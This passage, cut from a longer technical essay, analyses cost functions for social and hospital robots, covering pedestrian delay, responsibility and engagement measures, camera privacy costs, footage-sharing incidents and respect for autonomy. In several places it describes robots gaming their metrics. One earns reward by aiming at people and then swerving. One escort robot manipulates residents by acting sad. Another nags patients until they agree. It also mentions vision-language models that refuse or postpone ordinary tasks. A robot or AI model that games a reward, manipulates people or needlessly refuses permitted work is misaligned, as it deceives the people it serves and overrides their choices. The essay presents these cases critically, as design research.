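Suppose a pedestrian has 10 m to walk and a robot is coming straight at her. She drifts 1 m to the side by the halfway point and then back. Her path is 2√(5² + 1²) ≈ 10.2 m long, so the detour adds 20 cm and, at 1.25 m/s, delays her by 0.16 seconds. A man who waits for a hospital robot to clear a ward doorway can be delayed by 20 seconds without any detour.

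A robot parked on a kerb ramp barely affects someone who can step off the kerb beside it. A wheelchair user may have to go 40 m to the next ramp and 40 m back on the other side of the road, which takes her 80 seconds at 1 m/s. If about 500 pedestrians each lose 0.16 seconds, they also lose 80 seconds in total, so a penalty that adds up delay treats the two cases as equally bad. A designer who considers the wheelchair user's delay worse could square each person's delay before adding. Her delay then adds 6,400 to the penalty, while the 500 pedestrians together add about 13.

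Delay can be a cost at each step if the simulator knows where people are going. Let D(x) be the time a person at position x would need to reach their destination at their normal speed, with no robot around. The cost of a step of length Δt is

$$c_t = \Delta t + D(x_{t+1}) - D(x_t)$$

If she walks normally, D falls by Δt and the cost is zero. If she stands still, D doesn't change and the cost is Δt. Ignoring discounting, the D terms cancel over the trip, leaving her delay, which is the time she took minus the time she would have needed. The man in the doorway adds 0.25 to the cost at each quarter-second step, for a total of 20 after 80 steps, so the robot now has a reason to move.

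Simulated people who can't see the robot, as in the training by Van Der Meer and colleagues, never slow down for it, so the delay it causes them is always zero. To train on delay, the designer needs simulated people who wait, sidestep and turn back roughly as real people would.

People also delay one another, so in a crowd the formula above would penalize the robot for every second that someone spends stuck behind other pedestrians. The designer can run each scene twice from the same starting positions, once with the robot and once without it, and penalize the robot only for the difference in delay. This roughly doubles the simulation needed, and a single pair of runs may be misleading because one small sidestep can change who meets whom later. Averaging over many pairs would help.

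Even a perfect measurement of delay would miss a pedestrian who twisted sideways and lifted a bag to avoid the robot, because she probably lost less than a second. Measuring her detour wouldn't show whether the robot also moved aside or left all the avoiding to her, since the detour is 20 cm either way.

### Who did the avoiding

Most of the standard measures don't distinguish a robot that makes a person move aside from one that moves aside itself. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated a robot and a person who start 20 m apart and head straight for each other. In one run the robot keeps going and the person moves aside, and in another they swap roles. Both runs have the same average clearance (1.18 m) and the same shortest time to collision (3.63 seconds), and three other measures of distance and predicted conflict are also identical.

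Measures of smoothness wrongly favour a robot that makes people move out of its way over one that goes around them. The first robot never brakes or turns, so its acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are zero. The second has to swerve, so it scores as less smooth.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, develop a measure of who resolves a conflict. It starts by predicting how closely two agents will pass if neither changes speed or direction. If **r** is the position of one relative to the other and **v** is their relative velocity, the predicted miss is

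$$m = \frac{|\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{v}|}{|\mathbf{v}|}$$

which is the distance between their centres at the closest point. With r₁ and r₂ as the radii of the two agents, the conflict potential is

$$CP = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{m}{r_1 + r_2}\right)$$

Suppose a person is 12 m ahead of the robot and 0.4 m to one side, and the two approach each other on parallel lines at a combined speed of 2 m/s. The predicted miss is 0.4 m. The robot and the person each have a radius of 0.5 m, as in the simulations by Probst and colleagues, so the conflict potential is 1 − 0.4/1.0 = 0.6. It would be 1 on a direct collision course and 0 for a predicted miss of 1 m or more.

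Nobody needs to react to a conflict a minute away, so Probst and colleagues multiply the conflict potential by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the last 12 seconds before the closest point. They call the product the conflict. In this example the closest point is 6 seconds away, so the weight is 0.5 and the conflict is 0.3.

To work out who changed the conflict, the software recalculates it at each time step as if one agent had kept its previous velocity, and compares the result with the actual value. If the person turns slightly and the predicted miss distance grows to 0.7 m, the conflict is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Without her turn it would have been 0.3, so she has removed 0.15. The robot hasn't changed its velocity, so it has removed none of the conflict.

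An agent's Responsibility is the total conflict it removes over the encounter, divided by all the conflict that built up. Engagement is the corresponding share for actions that make the conflict worse, such as turning towards someone. Any conflict that neither agent causes or removes is assigned to "time". If both agents keep going and collide, all the Responsibility goes to time.

In the simulated head-on encounters, the person had 100% of the Responsibility when only she avoided the robot, 0% when only the robot avoided her, and 50% when both reacted. A collision cost would be zero in the first two cases because neither involved a collision.

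Responsibility doesn't measure who *should* have moved. In another simulation, a robot moving at 1 m/s came up behind a woman walking at 0.5 m/s. In one version she jumped out of its way, and in another the robot went around her. Her share of the Responsibility was 0% in the second version, which wasn't her fault, since she couldn't see the robot. The patient with the drip stand is in the same position. A designer might reasonably require a share near 100% from a robot that overtakes someone and accept 50% from one that meets someone face to face.

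The crowd simulations come closest to what the field researchers saw. Twenty simulated people crossed a 10 m by 10 m square while a robot drove through. When the robot ignored everyone, the people did a median of about 99% of the avoiding. A second robot could detect only what was within a metre and reacted when a collision was imminent. It did a median of 3% of the avoiding, because people had usually avoided the collision before it reacted. A third robot, steered by the same model as the simulated people, did a median of 33%.

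It also had a median Engagement of 23%, because a robot that manoeuvres more will sometimes avoid one person by turning towards another, so the two measures should be used together. When a robot drove between two people walking as a pair, it accounted for 56% of the build-up of conflict with one of them, but no conflict with him arose when it went around the pair on the side away from him. Engagement should also detect what Chaney described, because each time the robot followed him across the pavement, it would have restored a conflict that he had just removed.

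Probst and colleagues suggest that training could use these measures. Responsibility is awkward as a cost per step because the total conflict is known only when the encounter ends. The amount of conflict a person removes at each step is easier to use. In the example above, the robot would have a cost of 0.15 for the step in which she turned. If the robot turns early, she has no conflict left to remove. The state has to include everyone's previous velocity, and the simulated people again have to react. Rewarding the robot for its own Responsibility would be riskier, because it could aim at people to earn reward for swerving away, unless a penalty for Engagement outweighed the gain.

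The formula has a weakness when a stopped robot blocks the way. If there is room to walk around the robot, the person who does so correctly gets 100% of the Responsibility. But if the robot is parked across the ward doorway, a man walking straight towards it gets no credit for slowing down, because the predicted miss distance stays at zero. Once he stops, the relative velocity is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Even if the software substitutes a value, the measure was not designed to count how long he waits.

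So far, these results come only from simulation. Probst and colleagues plan to compare the measures with recordings of real pedestrians, and then to ask people how much of the avoiding they expect a robot to do.

### Comparing with a robot that stops

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, put a measure of obstruction into the training of a real robot. Their system steers by camera and tries not to change where people walk. It relies on a model that predicts a person's next eight positions from the recent movements of both person and robot, together with the robot's planned movement. The software runs the model twice, once with the actual plan and once with a plan in which the robot stops where it is. The cost is the average squared distance between the two predicted paths:

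$$J = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big\lVert \hat h^{\,\text{stop}}_{t+i} - \hat h^{\,\text{plan}}_{t+i} \big\rVert^2$$

If, at all eight points, the robot's plan would push someone 0.3 m off the path they would take past a stationary robot, the cost is 0.09.

A prediction like this needs data on how people react to robots. Hirose and colleagues collected 75 hours of it in university buildings, with over 4,000 encounters. For half of the data, the robot deliberately drove close to people. A prediction model trained on the real recordings, including these close encounters, had a mean squared error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0147 for one trained only on simulated pedestrians.

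The training calculates how a small change in the robot's plan would alter the person's predicted path and adjusts the policy accordingly, so it isn't model-free. A model-free learner could use J as an ordinary cost, but it would still need the prediction model to calculate J.

In 15 test runs, the new robot hit pedestrians once, compared with 20 times for an earlier system with no cost for disturbing people. The new robot reached its goal every time, while the earlier system did so in 80% of runs. Seventeen people who walked around the robots rated the new one higher on all four questions about its behaviour.

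It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the obstruction cost, because Hirose and colleagues also penalised the robot for entering a person's space, which they set at 0.45 m, and didn't test the two terms separately. That penalty could easily account for most of the drop in collisions. They also didn't measure how far people strayed from their intended paths in the tests, which the obstruction cost is meant to reduce. The prediction model clearly mattered, though. The robot hit pedestrians eight times and reached its goal in only two thirds of runs when it had both terms but not the data from deliberate close encounters.

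J also fails to penalize a robot for stopping in people's way, such as in a doorway. If the robot plans to stop, the two plans that J compares are the same, so the two predictions are the same and the cost is zero.

Worse, the cost can discourage it from leaving. Suppose the robot is already blocking the ward doorway and the man is waiting a metre away. If it stays, he stays, and J is 0. If it drives off, he walks forward, say 0.25 m per step, and ends up 2 m from where he would have been. Then

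$$J = \frac{0.25^2\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 8^2)}{8} \approx 1.59$$

so letting him through costs far more than pushing someone 0.3 m off course. The personal-space term doesn't help, because it applies only when the robot's centre is within 0.7 m of him. The reward for reaching the robot's own goal may eventually get it moving, but a robot whose goal is to wait outside the ward has no such reason. And if someone else is walking nearby, the man may not count at all. When there are several people, the training uses only the nearest one who is moving.

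Hirose and colleagues note that the comparison could instead be with an absent robot. Changing only this reference behaviour reverses the result for the man in the doorway. Without the robot he would walk through, so the penalty is now 1.59 for blocking him and zero for moving away at once.

Simulating the robot's absence is harder with the existing data, because the robot made all of the recordings. The designer would need recordings of the same corridors without it. The robot also can't reduce the new cost to zero on a busy pavement, because anything that takes up space makes people adjust a little. A more lenient baseline would compare the robot with a considerate pedestrian on the same errand and penalize only the disturbance beyond what that pedestrian would cause.

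### What the person would have done

To decide whether a robot has made someone change course, Probst and colleagues also need to know what course that person would otherwise have taken. They write that with perfect information, they would compare the person's path with the best path to that person's goal. Since they rarely have that information, they assume that everyone would have kept the same speed and direction, which they say works best in open spaces.

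A hospital corridor, unlike an open space, has doors along it, and the Responsibility calculation can count turning through one as avoiding the robot. Suppose a nurse is walking towards a ward door on her left, 2 m ahead, and the robot is parked 4 m ahead, directly in line with her. At constant velocity she would walk into it, so the conflict potential is 1. When she turns into the ward, as she had planned, the conflict potential drops to 0. The calculation gives her 100% of the Responsibility for avoiding the robot, although it was never in her way.

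A robot parked in the ward doorway blocks the nurse completely, but the conflict potential is 0 because the robot's centre is 1.2 m to the side of the line she is walking along and their radii add up to only 1 m. She sees that she can't get in and carries on to another entrance. Because she hasn't changed speed or direction, this measure doesn't count the blocked doorway as an effect on her.

The constant-velocity reference also misses lasting slowdowns, because it resets at every step to the person's current velocity. If someone gets stuck behind a slow robot and drops from 1.25 m/s to 0.5 m/s, their reference drops to 0.5 m/s too. They could then follow the robot for ten minutes without adding to the measured conflict.

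All of these errors disappear if the reference is the nurse's path to her goal. Turning into the ward is what she would have done anyway, and walking past the door is a clear departure from that path. Outside a simulator, though, the robot would have to guess her goal, and guessing wrong can be worse than not guessing at all. According to Serve, the robot that blocked Chaney had a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions.

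A hospital can still find out whether its robots block the door to a ward without guessing what any one person wants. If 40 of every 100 people who walk down the corridor turn into the ward when no robot is there, and only 10 do when one is parked in the doorway, the robot is probably turning away about 30. This comparison can show that a trained policy needs to change, but it can't supply a cost at each step because it doesn't identify which people the robot turned away. Somebody would also have to record everyone who passes the ward, probably for days.

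## Intruding on privacy

Recording everyone who passes a ward over several days would show whether the robot blocks the door, but it would also show who visited whom. A robot that takes extra care with newcomers also intrudes on privacy, because it has to recognise everyone else.

A robot can intrude on privacy in four ways. It can enter a private space, such as an occupied bathroom. It can look at or listen to people. Its operator can keep or share what it records. And someone can infer facts that the recordings don't show directly, such as that a patient walks more slowly than she did a month ago.

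Of the ways a robot can intrude on privacy, only entering, looking and listening depend on how it moves. Suppose two robots drive the same route past an open door while nurses wash a patient inside. One deletes its video within a second and the other uploads it. Their positions, speeds and camera angles match at every step, so any cost based on motion alone is the same for both.

### Making the robot pay for what its camera sees

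Entering a private room is the easiest of these intrusions to prevent. A designer can mark private rooms on the map, and a shield can block any action that would take the robot into one. *Privacy-Aware Smart Cameras* (2026) applies the same idea to filming. Its method chooses where a network of cameras should point and requires their coverage of private areas to be exactly zero. If filming a private area only added a penalty, better coverage elsewhere could outweigh it.

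A rule that strict may leave a hospital robot with nowhere to go, because people are visible from most corridors. The alternative is to let the robot see people but make it pay for doing so. Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Robots as AI Double Agents*, mark a sphere of radius 40 cm around each person's head as private and model the camera's view as a cone 42° wide that reaches 2 m. A short piece of path of length ℓ then costs

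$$c = \begin{cases} w\,\ell & \text{if the cone touches a private sphere}\\ \ell / w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With w = 2, a metre in view of someone's head costs 2 and any other metre costs 0.5, so the robot will travel up to four metres out of view to avoid one metre in view. In general the limit is w² metres, so with w = 10 it is 100 metres.

Shome and colleagues tested a privacy cost on a simulated robot among one, three or nine people, with 100 random trips in each scene. When the planner ignored privacy, the camera had someone's head in view for about a quarter of the average path in the three-person scene. The privacy cost reduced this share to below 0.25% in every scene, and the paths stayed fairly short. It probably helped that the robot could turn the camera on its wrist or head away from people without changing its route.

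Swapping the two weights makes the robot seek people out. At w = 2, it kept someone in view for more than 58% of the path on average, and its paths were less than 1.4 times as long as normal. Shome and colleagues worry most about this case because people have little reason to suspect a robot that does its job almost as well as before.

The formula misses some intrusions on privacy. Its penalty depends on how many metres the robot travels, so a robot that stops and keeps its camera on someone incurs none. The patient in the hospital corridor example was 3 m from the camera, outside the 2 m cone, so filming her would not count as seeing her. The sphere also covers only her head, though other parts of her body need privacy more while nurses wash her.

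Shome and colleagues gave a path planner everyone's position. A model-free learner could use a similar cost, because whether someone is in view depends only on where the robot, its camera and the people are at that step. The simulator would need walls and doors that block the view, and the policy would need an action that turns or covers the camera. Listening is harder to model because sound travels around corners.

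### Two routes through the hospital

Charging by the second instead of by the metre fixes the problem of staring. A designer can also give each setting k a weight w_k, so that the cost of a trip is

$$C = \sum_k w_k T_k$$

where T_k is the number of seconds for which the camera sees people in that setting. Suppose the delivery robot can reach the nurses' station past the wards in 40 seconds or along a public corridor in 60. The weights and times here are invented:

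| What the camera sees | Weight per second | Past the wards | Public corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient having a wash | 10 | 4 s | 0 s |
| Patients in bed | 3 | 6 s | 2 s |
| People walking | 0.2 | 20 s | 45 s |
| **Total time in view** | | **30 s** | **47 s** |
| **Privacy cost C** | | **62** | **15** |

The route past the wards looks better without weights because the robot films people for less time. When the weights are applied, the public corridor has a privacy penalty 47 points lower. If one point is worth one second of travel, the robot should take the corridor, even though it adds 20 seconds.

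A mistake about the setting can change the robot's route. If the software misclassifies the patient having a wash as lying in bed, her weight drops from 10 to 3 and the cost of the ward route to 34. The public corridor then saves only 19 points, one too few to justify the detour, so the robot drives past her door.

Adding up the seconds a person is in view is also questionable, because one clear picture may do most of the harm. A robot that passes the door twice as fast sees the patient for 2 seconds instead of 4, but at 30 frames per second it still takes 60 pictures of her. Hurrying past an open door can also startle someone coming out. The designer could instead penalize mainly the first clear view of each person, but the state would then have to record whom the robot has already seen.

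Patients may want different weights on privacy. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Generating Fine-Grained Visual Privacy Policies in Homes* (2025) tests whether AI models can write privacy rules to suit different users, from the "privacy fundamentalist" to the "privacy unconcerned". A hospital could ask its patients about their preferences, but it can't easily ask everyone who walks down the corridor.

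### Asking a model what is private

Assigning a weight to every room by hand is tedious, and a room's use changes during the day. *PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024) instead uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, to judge privacy. Its software finds several routes through a building and draws each one on an overhead map. GPT-4 Turbo then picks the most private route for an errand, such as taking a classified file to the HR office. The software queries the model five times and uses the most common answer.

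In scans of three buildings, the chosen routes were 47% to 62% longer than the shortest ones. They cut a privacy risk score by about half in two buildings and by either 35% or 24% in the third, for which the paper gives two different results.

PANav's score is calculated from the shape of the map, without data on people or the robot's camera. It is highest at the points farthest from offices, meeting rooms and other obstacles, on the assumption that open areas are crowded. This makes some sense for PANav's main purpose, which is to stop people from seeing what the robot carries. But the score may be backwards for what the robot sees, because a robot that keeps close to office doors gets a low score even though it has a good view inside.

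A later study, *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025), tested the models' judgement more directly, using scenes described in text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 59% of scenarios with changing surroundings. When a task came with a privacy request, models put the task ahead of the request in up to 86% of cases.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, replaced the text with images, video and sound from simulated homes, offices and public places. They tested 12 models. In one test, models had to choose the action that people had rated most appropriate, and the best model did so 65% of the time. Nine out of ten models asked to deliver water chose to talk to a resident who was on the phone. Some models were too cautious, and either knocked before cleaning an empty office or postponed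 the cleaning.

In another test, the model was shown someone hiding an object and told that it should stay private. A second person, who knew nothing of this, then asked the robot to move everything on the desk. The right answer was to choose the two actions that left the hidden object alone and reject the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro got this exactly right in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing, and most other models scored 30% or lower. Two models were more likely to obey the command and expose the object when they reasoned step by step before answering.

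*RobotValues* (2026) found similar priorities in household dilemmas, where several models ranked safety and accommodation above privacy. Stronger models released since these tests may do better, but a hospital would still want to compare a model's answers with those of its own patients before using the model's answers as weights.

In cluttered rooms, the models that Wang and colleagues tested often missed private items such as medical records. With close-up views, most of them found about 80% of the items, however cluttered the room was. But even a robot with perfect judgement may already have recorded a letter's contents by the time it is close enough to tell whether the letter is private.

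### Who receives the recording

Weights that vary by setting still measure privacy only by what the camera sees. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information is gathered and passed on according to the norms of the context it belongs to, such as healthcare or friendship. Patients lose no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but they do if the doctor tells their employer.

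Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such norms with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions on which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent

Sending the robot's video of the patient to a nurse because the patient has fallen is probably an appropriate flow of information, but sending it to a contractor who labels images probably isn't. The two flows have the same subject, sender and type of information, and differ only in the recipient and the conditions. Often nobody has decided who the recipient will be or what conditions apply when the robot passes the patient's door.

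A designer could try to penalize the robot for the expected harm. If each second of video has a 1% chance of reaching the wrong people, and the harm would then be 1,000, the expected harm is 10 per second. This is the same as a visibility cost with a weight of 10. The robot can reduce this cost only by looking less, while the chance of a leak depends on the company's computers, contracts and staff. If the company halves that chance, the correct weight falls to 5, even though nothing in the corridor has changed.

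Nissenbaum also warns against treating contexts as places, and this warning applies to any method that gives each room a weight. A doctor and a delivery robot can stand at the same bedside, but only the doctor has a medical reason to look at the patient. Being seen in public is also different when there is a camera, because people can no longer see who is watching them.

It is even harder to set a penalty for inferring private facts about people. Nissenbaum points out that raw data such as location coordinates seem to have no meaning, so privacy norms don't obviously cover them. Yet a log of laser detections might show that the same person visits the cancer clinic every Tuesday. The harm would come when someone analysed the log, perhaps months after the robot's trip. A robot that guesses people's goals to keep out of their way makes such inferences while it drives.

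An attempted theft in Los Angeles shows how much a robot's intrusion on privacy depends on who receives its footage. In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve delivery robot, in a case that ended in convictions. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* reports that a Serve employee emailed the robot's video to the police in March, and that the company later supplied footage in response to a subpoena. 404 Media describes the email as unprompted, while Serve says the police asked for the video.

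*Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"* (Westside Today, 2023) reports the LAPD's statement that robot companies give it video only when the companies are victims of a crime. Most people would probably accept that, but Chris Gilliard, an expert on surveillance, asked what Serve would do if the police wanted it to watch a particular area. Watching an area for the police would be far more intrusive, even if the robots drove exactly as they do now.

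Two lawsuits in Chicago raise the same issue with other recipients. Two customers sued Coco and Serve on 9 October 2026, alleging that the robots measured their faces and hands without consent and that the companies keep the data to train AI. La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* reports that both companies deny collecting biometric data. Coco says it shares information about pavement hazards with a navigation app for blind people. Few pedestrians would mind the app receiving this information, even if it came from a camera that had also filmed them.

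Contextual integrity doesn't always give a clear answer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) explains that applying the theory to a new technology starts with finding a similar, familiar setting and checking whether the flow of information follows that setting's norms. If it doesn't, the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values may still justify the flow. A delivery robot could be like a passer-by who happens to see you or like a stranger who films everyone on the street. Diamantis expects companies to win such arguments in court because they can afford to make more of them. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which relies on the theory, accepts that some flows have no settled norm.

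This uncertainty makes the harm hard to quantify, but a hospital can control many flows of information without quantifying it. For example, it can apply the rule "No video leaves the building without a court order" to the system that stores the video, so the robot doesn't have to learn the rule and an auditor can check whether the hospital follows it.

### Avoiding people without filming them clearly

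A robot has to sense people to avoid hitting them. Serve responded to the Chicago lawsuit by saying that its robots need cameras and sensors to navigate safely, according to CBS News, and Shome and colleagues write that "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you". Some planners penalise a robot for failing to look. *Look as You Leap* (2025), for example, adds a cost that rises as the robot's view of objects or people of interest gets worse. If a designer combines privacy and collision costs in one weighted sum, a large enough privacy weight could teach the robot to turn its camera away and drive without seeing. Setting a separate limit on each cost, as in a CMDP, would prevent that trade-off.

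A robot needs much less visual detail to avoid a collision than to recognise a face. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 62 people, 77% of whom considered ordinary colour images intrusive. More of them saw depth images, which record distances instead of colours, as protecting privacy. They also preferred a camera that captures only a coarse image to software that blurs a sharp one. For faces and identity cards, most found 32 × 32 pixels or fewer acceptable, and many preferred 16 × 16 or fewer.

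In a second survey, of 149 people, participants chose lower resolutions for images taken 0.3 to 0.45 m from a face, passport or other private item than for images taken more than 3 m away. Closer images need a lower resolution because the same object covers more pixels. If a 32 × 32 camera has a 60° field of view, each pixel covers about 11 cm at a distance of 3 m, so a face 16 cm wide is one or two pixels wide. At 0.4 m, the same face is 11 pixels wide, and the resolution would have to drop to about 4 × 4 to keep it at one or two.

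Huang and colleagues therefore propose that the robot lower its camera's resolution as it approaches a person, with settings that users can adjust. But the robot most needs to know where someone is when it is 0.4 m away, and a 4 × 4 image would barely help. A laser scanner could locate the person at that range instead. The surveys measured preferences but not how well the robot navigated, and the participants were mostly young adults looking at still images.

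Software can also hide people in sharper video. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a method that conceals people, laptops and medicines while the robot drives, and is meant to leave enough information to detect and avoid pedestrians. The camera still captures the sharp image first, which is what Huang's participants wanted to avoid. Neither method removes the risk of identifying people, since their movements alone can make them recognisable.

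Processing images on the robot limits who can access them. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* describes Matic, a robot vacuum that does its processing on board and sends maps to the owner's phone over the home Wi-Fi. With the owner's consent, data can still pass through the cloud when they use the app away from home.

A robot vacuum with no remote video has no live picture to expose if its security fails. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that in February 2026, a software engineer who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller found that his login also opened the live cameras, microphones and floor plans of nearly 7,000 other vacuums. He told journalists instead of spying on anyone, and DJI fixed the fault.

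Deleting recordings limits how long they can do harm, but it also destroys evidence. In January 2026, a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo robotaxi. Jacobs reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* that by the time the police filed a warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the video from inside the car and had blurred the faces in the video from outside. Nearly six months after the theft, the police had no suspect. Serve also routinely deletes its video, except when there are compelling safety or security concerns. In 2023, it did not say how long it kept the rest.

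A rule that makes a robot delete its images doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere, and companies want copies to train better robots. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum filmed inside homes, and iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label them. Workers in Venezuela posted some of the images in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet (MIT Technology Review, *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, 2022). iRobot said that the people testing the robots had signed consent agreements and that the leak broke a confidentiality agreement. By then, iRobot had shared over 2 million images with Scale AI alone.

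## Overriding or narrowing people's choices

The hospital patient told the delivery robot to go away, but it stayed 0.3 m from her chair. Unlike the people who tested iRobot's vacuums, who had signed an agreement, she had not agreed to anything. Even if the robot caused her no discomfort and kept no pictures, staying there overrode a decision that was hers to make.

Autonomy here means directing one's actions by one's own reasons. (Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for a robot that works without an operator.) *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) defines it similarly, as the ability to make independent decisions, plan, and act to achieve one's own goals. People can lose autonomy without suffering any other harm, and they can exercise it by making a choice that turns out badly.

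A robot can fail to respect someone's autonomy in four ways:

- **Ignoring a refusal.** A feeding robot lifts another spoonful to a man's mouth after he has turned his head away.
- **Acting before asking.** A fetching robot clears a cup from a bedside table, although the patient was letting her tea cool.
- **Removing options.** A robot parks across the exit of a care home at night "for safety", so a resident can't sit in the garden.
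- **Steering someone without their knowledge.** An escort robot learns that residents come to therapy more readily when it droops its head and sounds sad, so it does this every time.

In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) worry that robots lifting and feeding older people could make them feel like objects, with even less control than they have with human carers. But they also describe a man in hospital who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. A robot wheelchair he could summon to take him to the toilet would have given him more control, so keeping robots away from people doesn't always protect their autonomy.

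Zhong and Schmiedel consulted 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home about a planned robot that would escort residents to therapy. They concluded that the robot may try to motivate a resident but must accept a refusal. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites earlier research in which many older adults preferred agents that wait for a request, because this left the decision with them.

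### Counting refusals

Ignored refusals and uninvited actions seem easy to log. If the robot recognises the word "stop", the training software can store the request in the state and add a cost of 1 for every step the robot carries on. A shield can go further and block every action except backing away, because halting alone could leave the robot beside a patient's chair.

The choice of what to count matters a great deal. Suppose a robot collects lunch trays from 90 patients, 30 of whom are still eating. One version asks at the bedside, hears every answer and obeys. Another asks from the doorway with its motor running, hears a third of the answers and treats silence as agreement. The last version doesn't ask, and leaves a tray alone only if the patient objects in time, which six of the 30 do. (These numbers are invented.)

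| Robot | Refusals heard | Refusals heard and ignored | Trays taken without hearing a yes | Trays taken from people still eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at the bedside | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks from the doorway | 10 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Doesn't ask | 6 | 0 | 84 | 24 |

A cost for every refusal heard ranks the three robots backwards. It is highest for the robot that takes nobody's lunch and lowest for the one that takes 24 lunches. A cost for refusals heard and ignored is the same for all three. Counting the trays each robot takes without hearing a yes ranks them correctly, because a robot can't lower that count by asking less or hearing worse.

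But the robot can also lower the count by nagging. If each repeat of the question has a one-in-five chance of getting a patient who is still eating to say yes, about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) will have said yes after five repeats. About 20 of the 30 then lose their lunch, and the log shows that they all agreed. The designer therefore needs a penalty for asking again, and the state has to record whom the robot has already asked.

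People don't always want to be asked every time either. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people rated how much in control they would feel with each of four household robots, on a five-point scale. Adding up the effects in the study's statistical model for each robot gives a rating about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acts by itself after the user has taught it the task than for one that the user steers. The rating is 2.0 points lower for a robot that a hired professional steers remotely, and 1.9 points lower for one that runs the manufacturer's program and can start chores without a command.

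Participants cared less about whether the robot acted by itself than about whether the user or someone else had decided what it would do. A cost for every action the user hasn't just approved would penalise a robot for following a routine its owner taught it. But participants wanted more control when the stakes were higher, such as when the robot was making a snack for a child with allergies. A designer could let people give standing permission for watering the plants and have the robot ask each time about medicine. The participants were all under 35 and imagined the robots, so older people who depend on one every day may feel differently.

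These counts depend on recognising an answer, and people don't always answer in words. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that consent around robots also involves touch, distance and gaze, and that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care. In a simulator, the cost can include refusals that the robot missed, but on a real ward someone would have to find those refusals in recordings.

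### Putting a number on options

It is harder to log the removal of options, because a resident who sees a robot across the exit may never try to leave. The harm lies in what she could have done, which makes avoiding it a "modal" task. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this without knowing what she wants. It is the information that a person's actions carry about later states:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\, H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \,\big]$$

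A is her action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about where she ends up, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns what she did. The maximum is over all probability distributions over A that she could choose from.

Suppose a person can reach four rooms, each by a different action that always works. If she is equally likely to choose each one, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and seeing which action she chooses removes all of it. Her empowerment is therefore 2 bits. If a robot blocks two of the rooms, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and if only one room is left, it falls to zero.

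If a robot wheelchair takes its user to one of four rooms at random, whatever she says, her empowerment is zero even though all four rooms are within reach. Her instructions carry no information about where she will end up, so the uncertainty about her destination is 2 bits whether or not her instructions are known.

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to robots in crowds. Its simulated robot calculates each person's empowerment from a map of the occupied space around them, and receives a reward for keeping their empowerment high.

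### Helping without knowing the goal

Most research on robot assistants has them work out what a person wants, for example with inverse reinforcement learning or assistance games. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tried to do without this step by adding empowerment to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant inferred the person's goal from their movements and had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not on the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further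 clues. With the empowerment assistant, the person always reached the goal but took longer, at 4.8 steps on average.

Du and colleagues then tested the method on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change the player's commands. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during play, so they replaced it with the variance of the craft's final position over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra term. They also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

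When the weight c_emp was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The substitute measure helps explain this because it depends on how many places the craft could go, not on who is steering. A stable craft in mid-air therefore scores well even if the player is trying to land.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger settings. Their assistant learns from experience to estimate, for each thing the person does,

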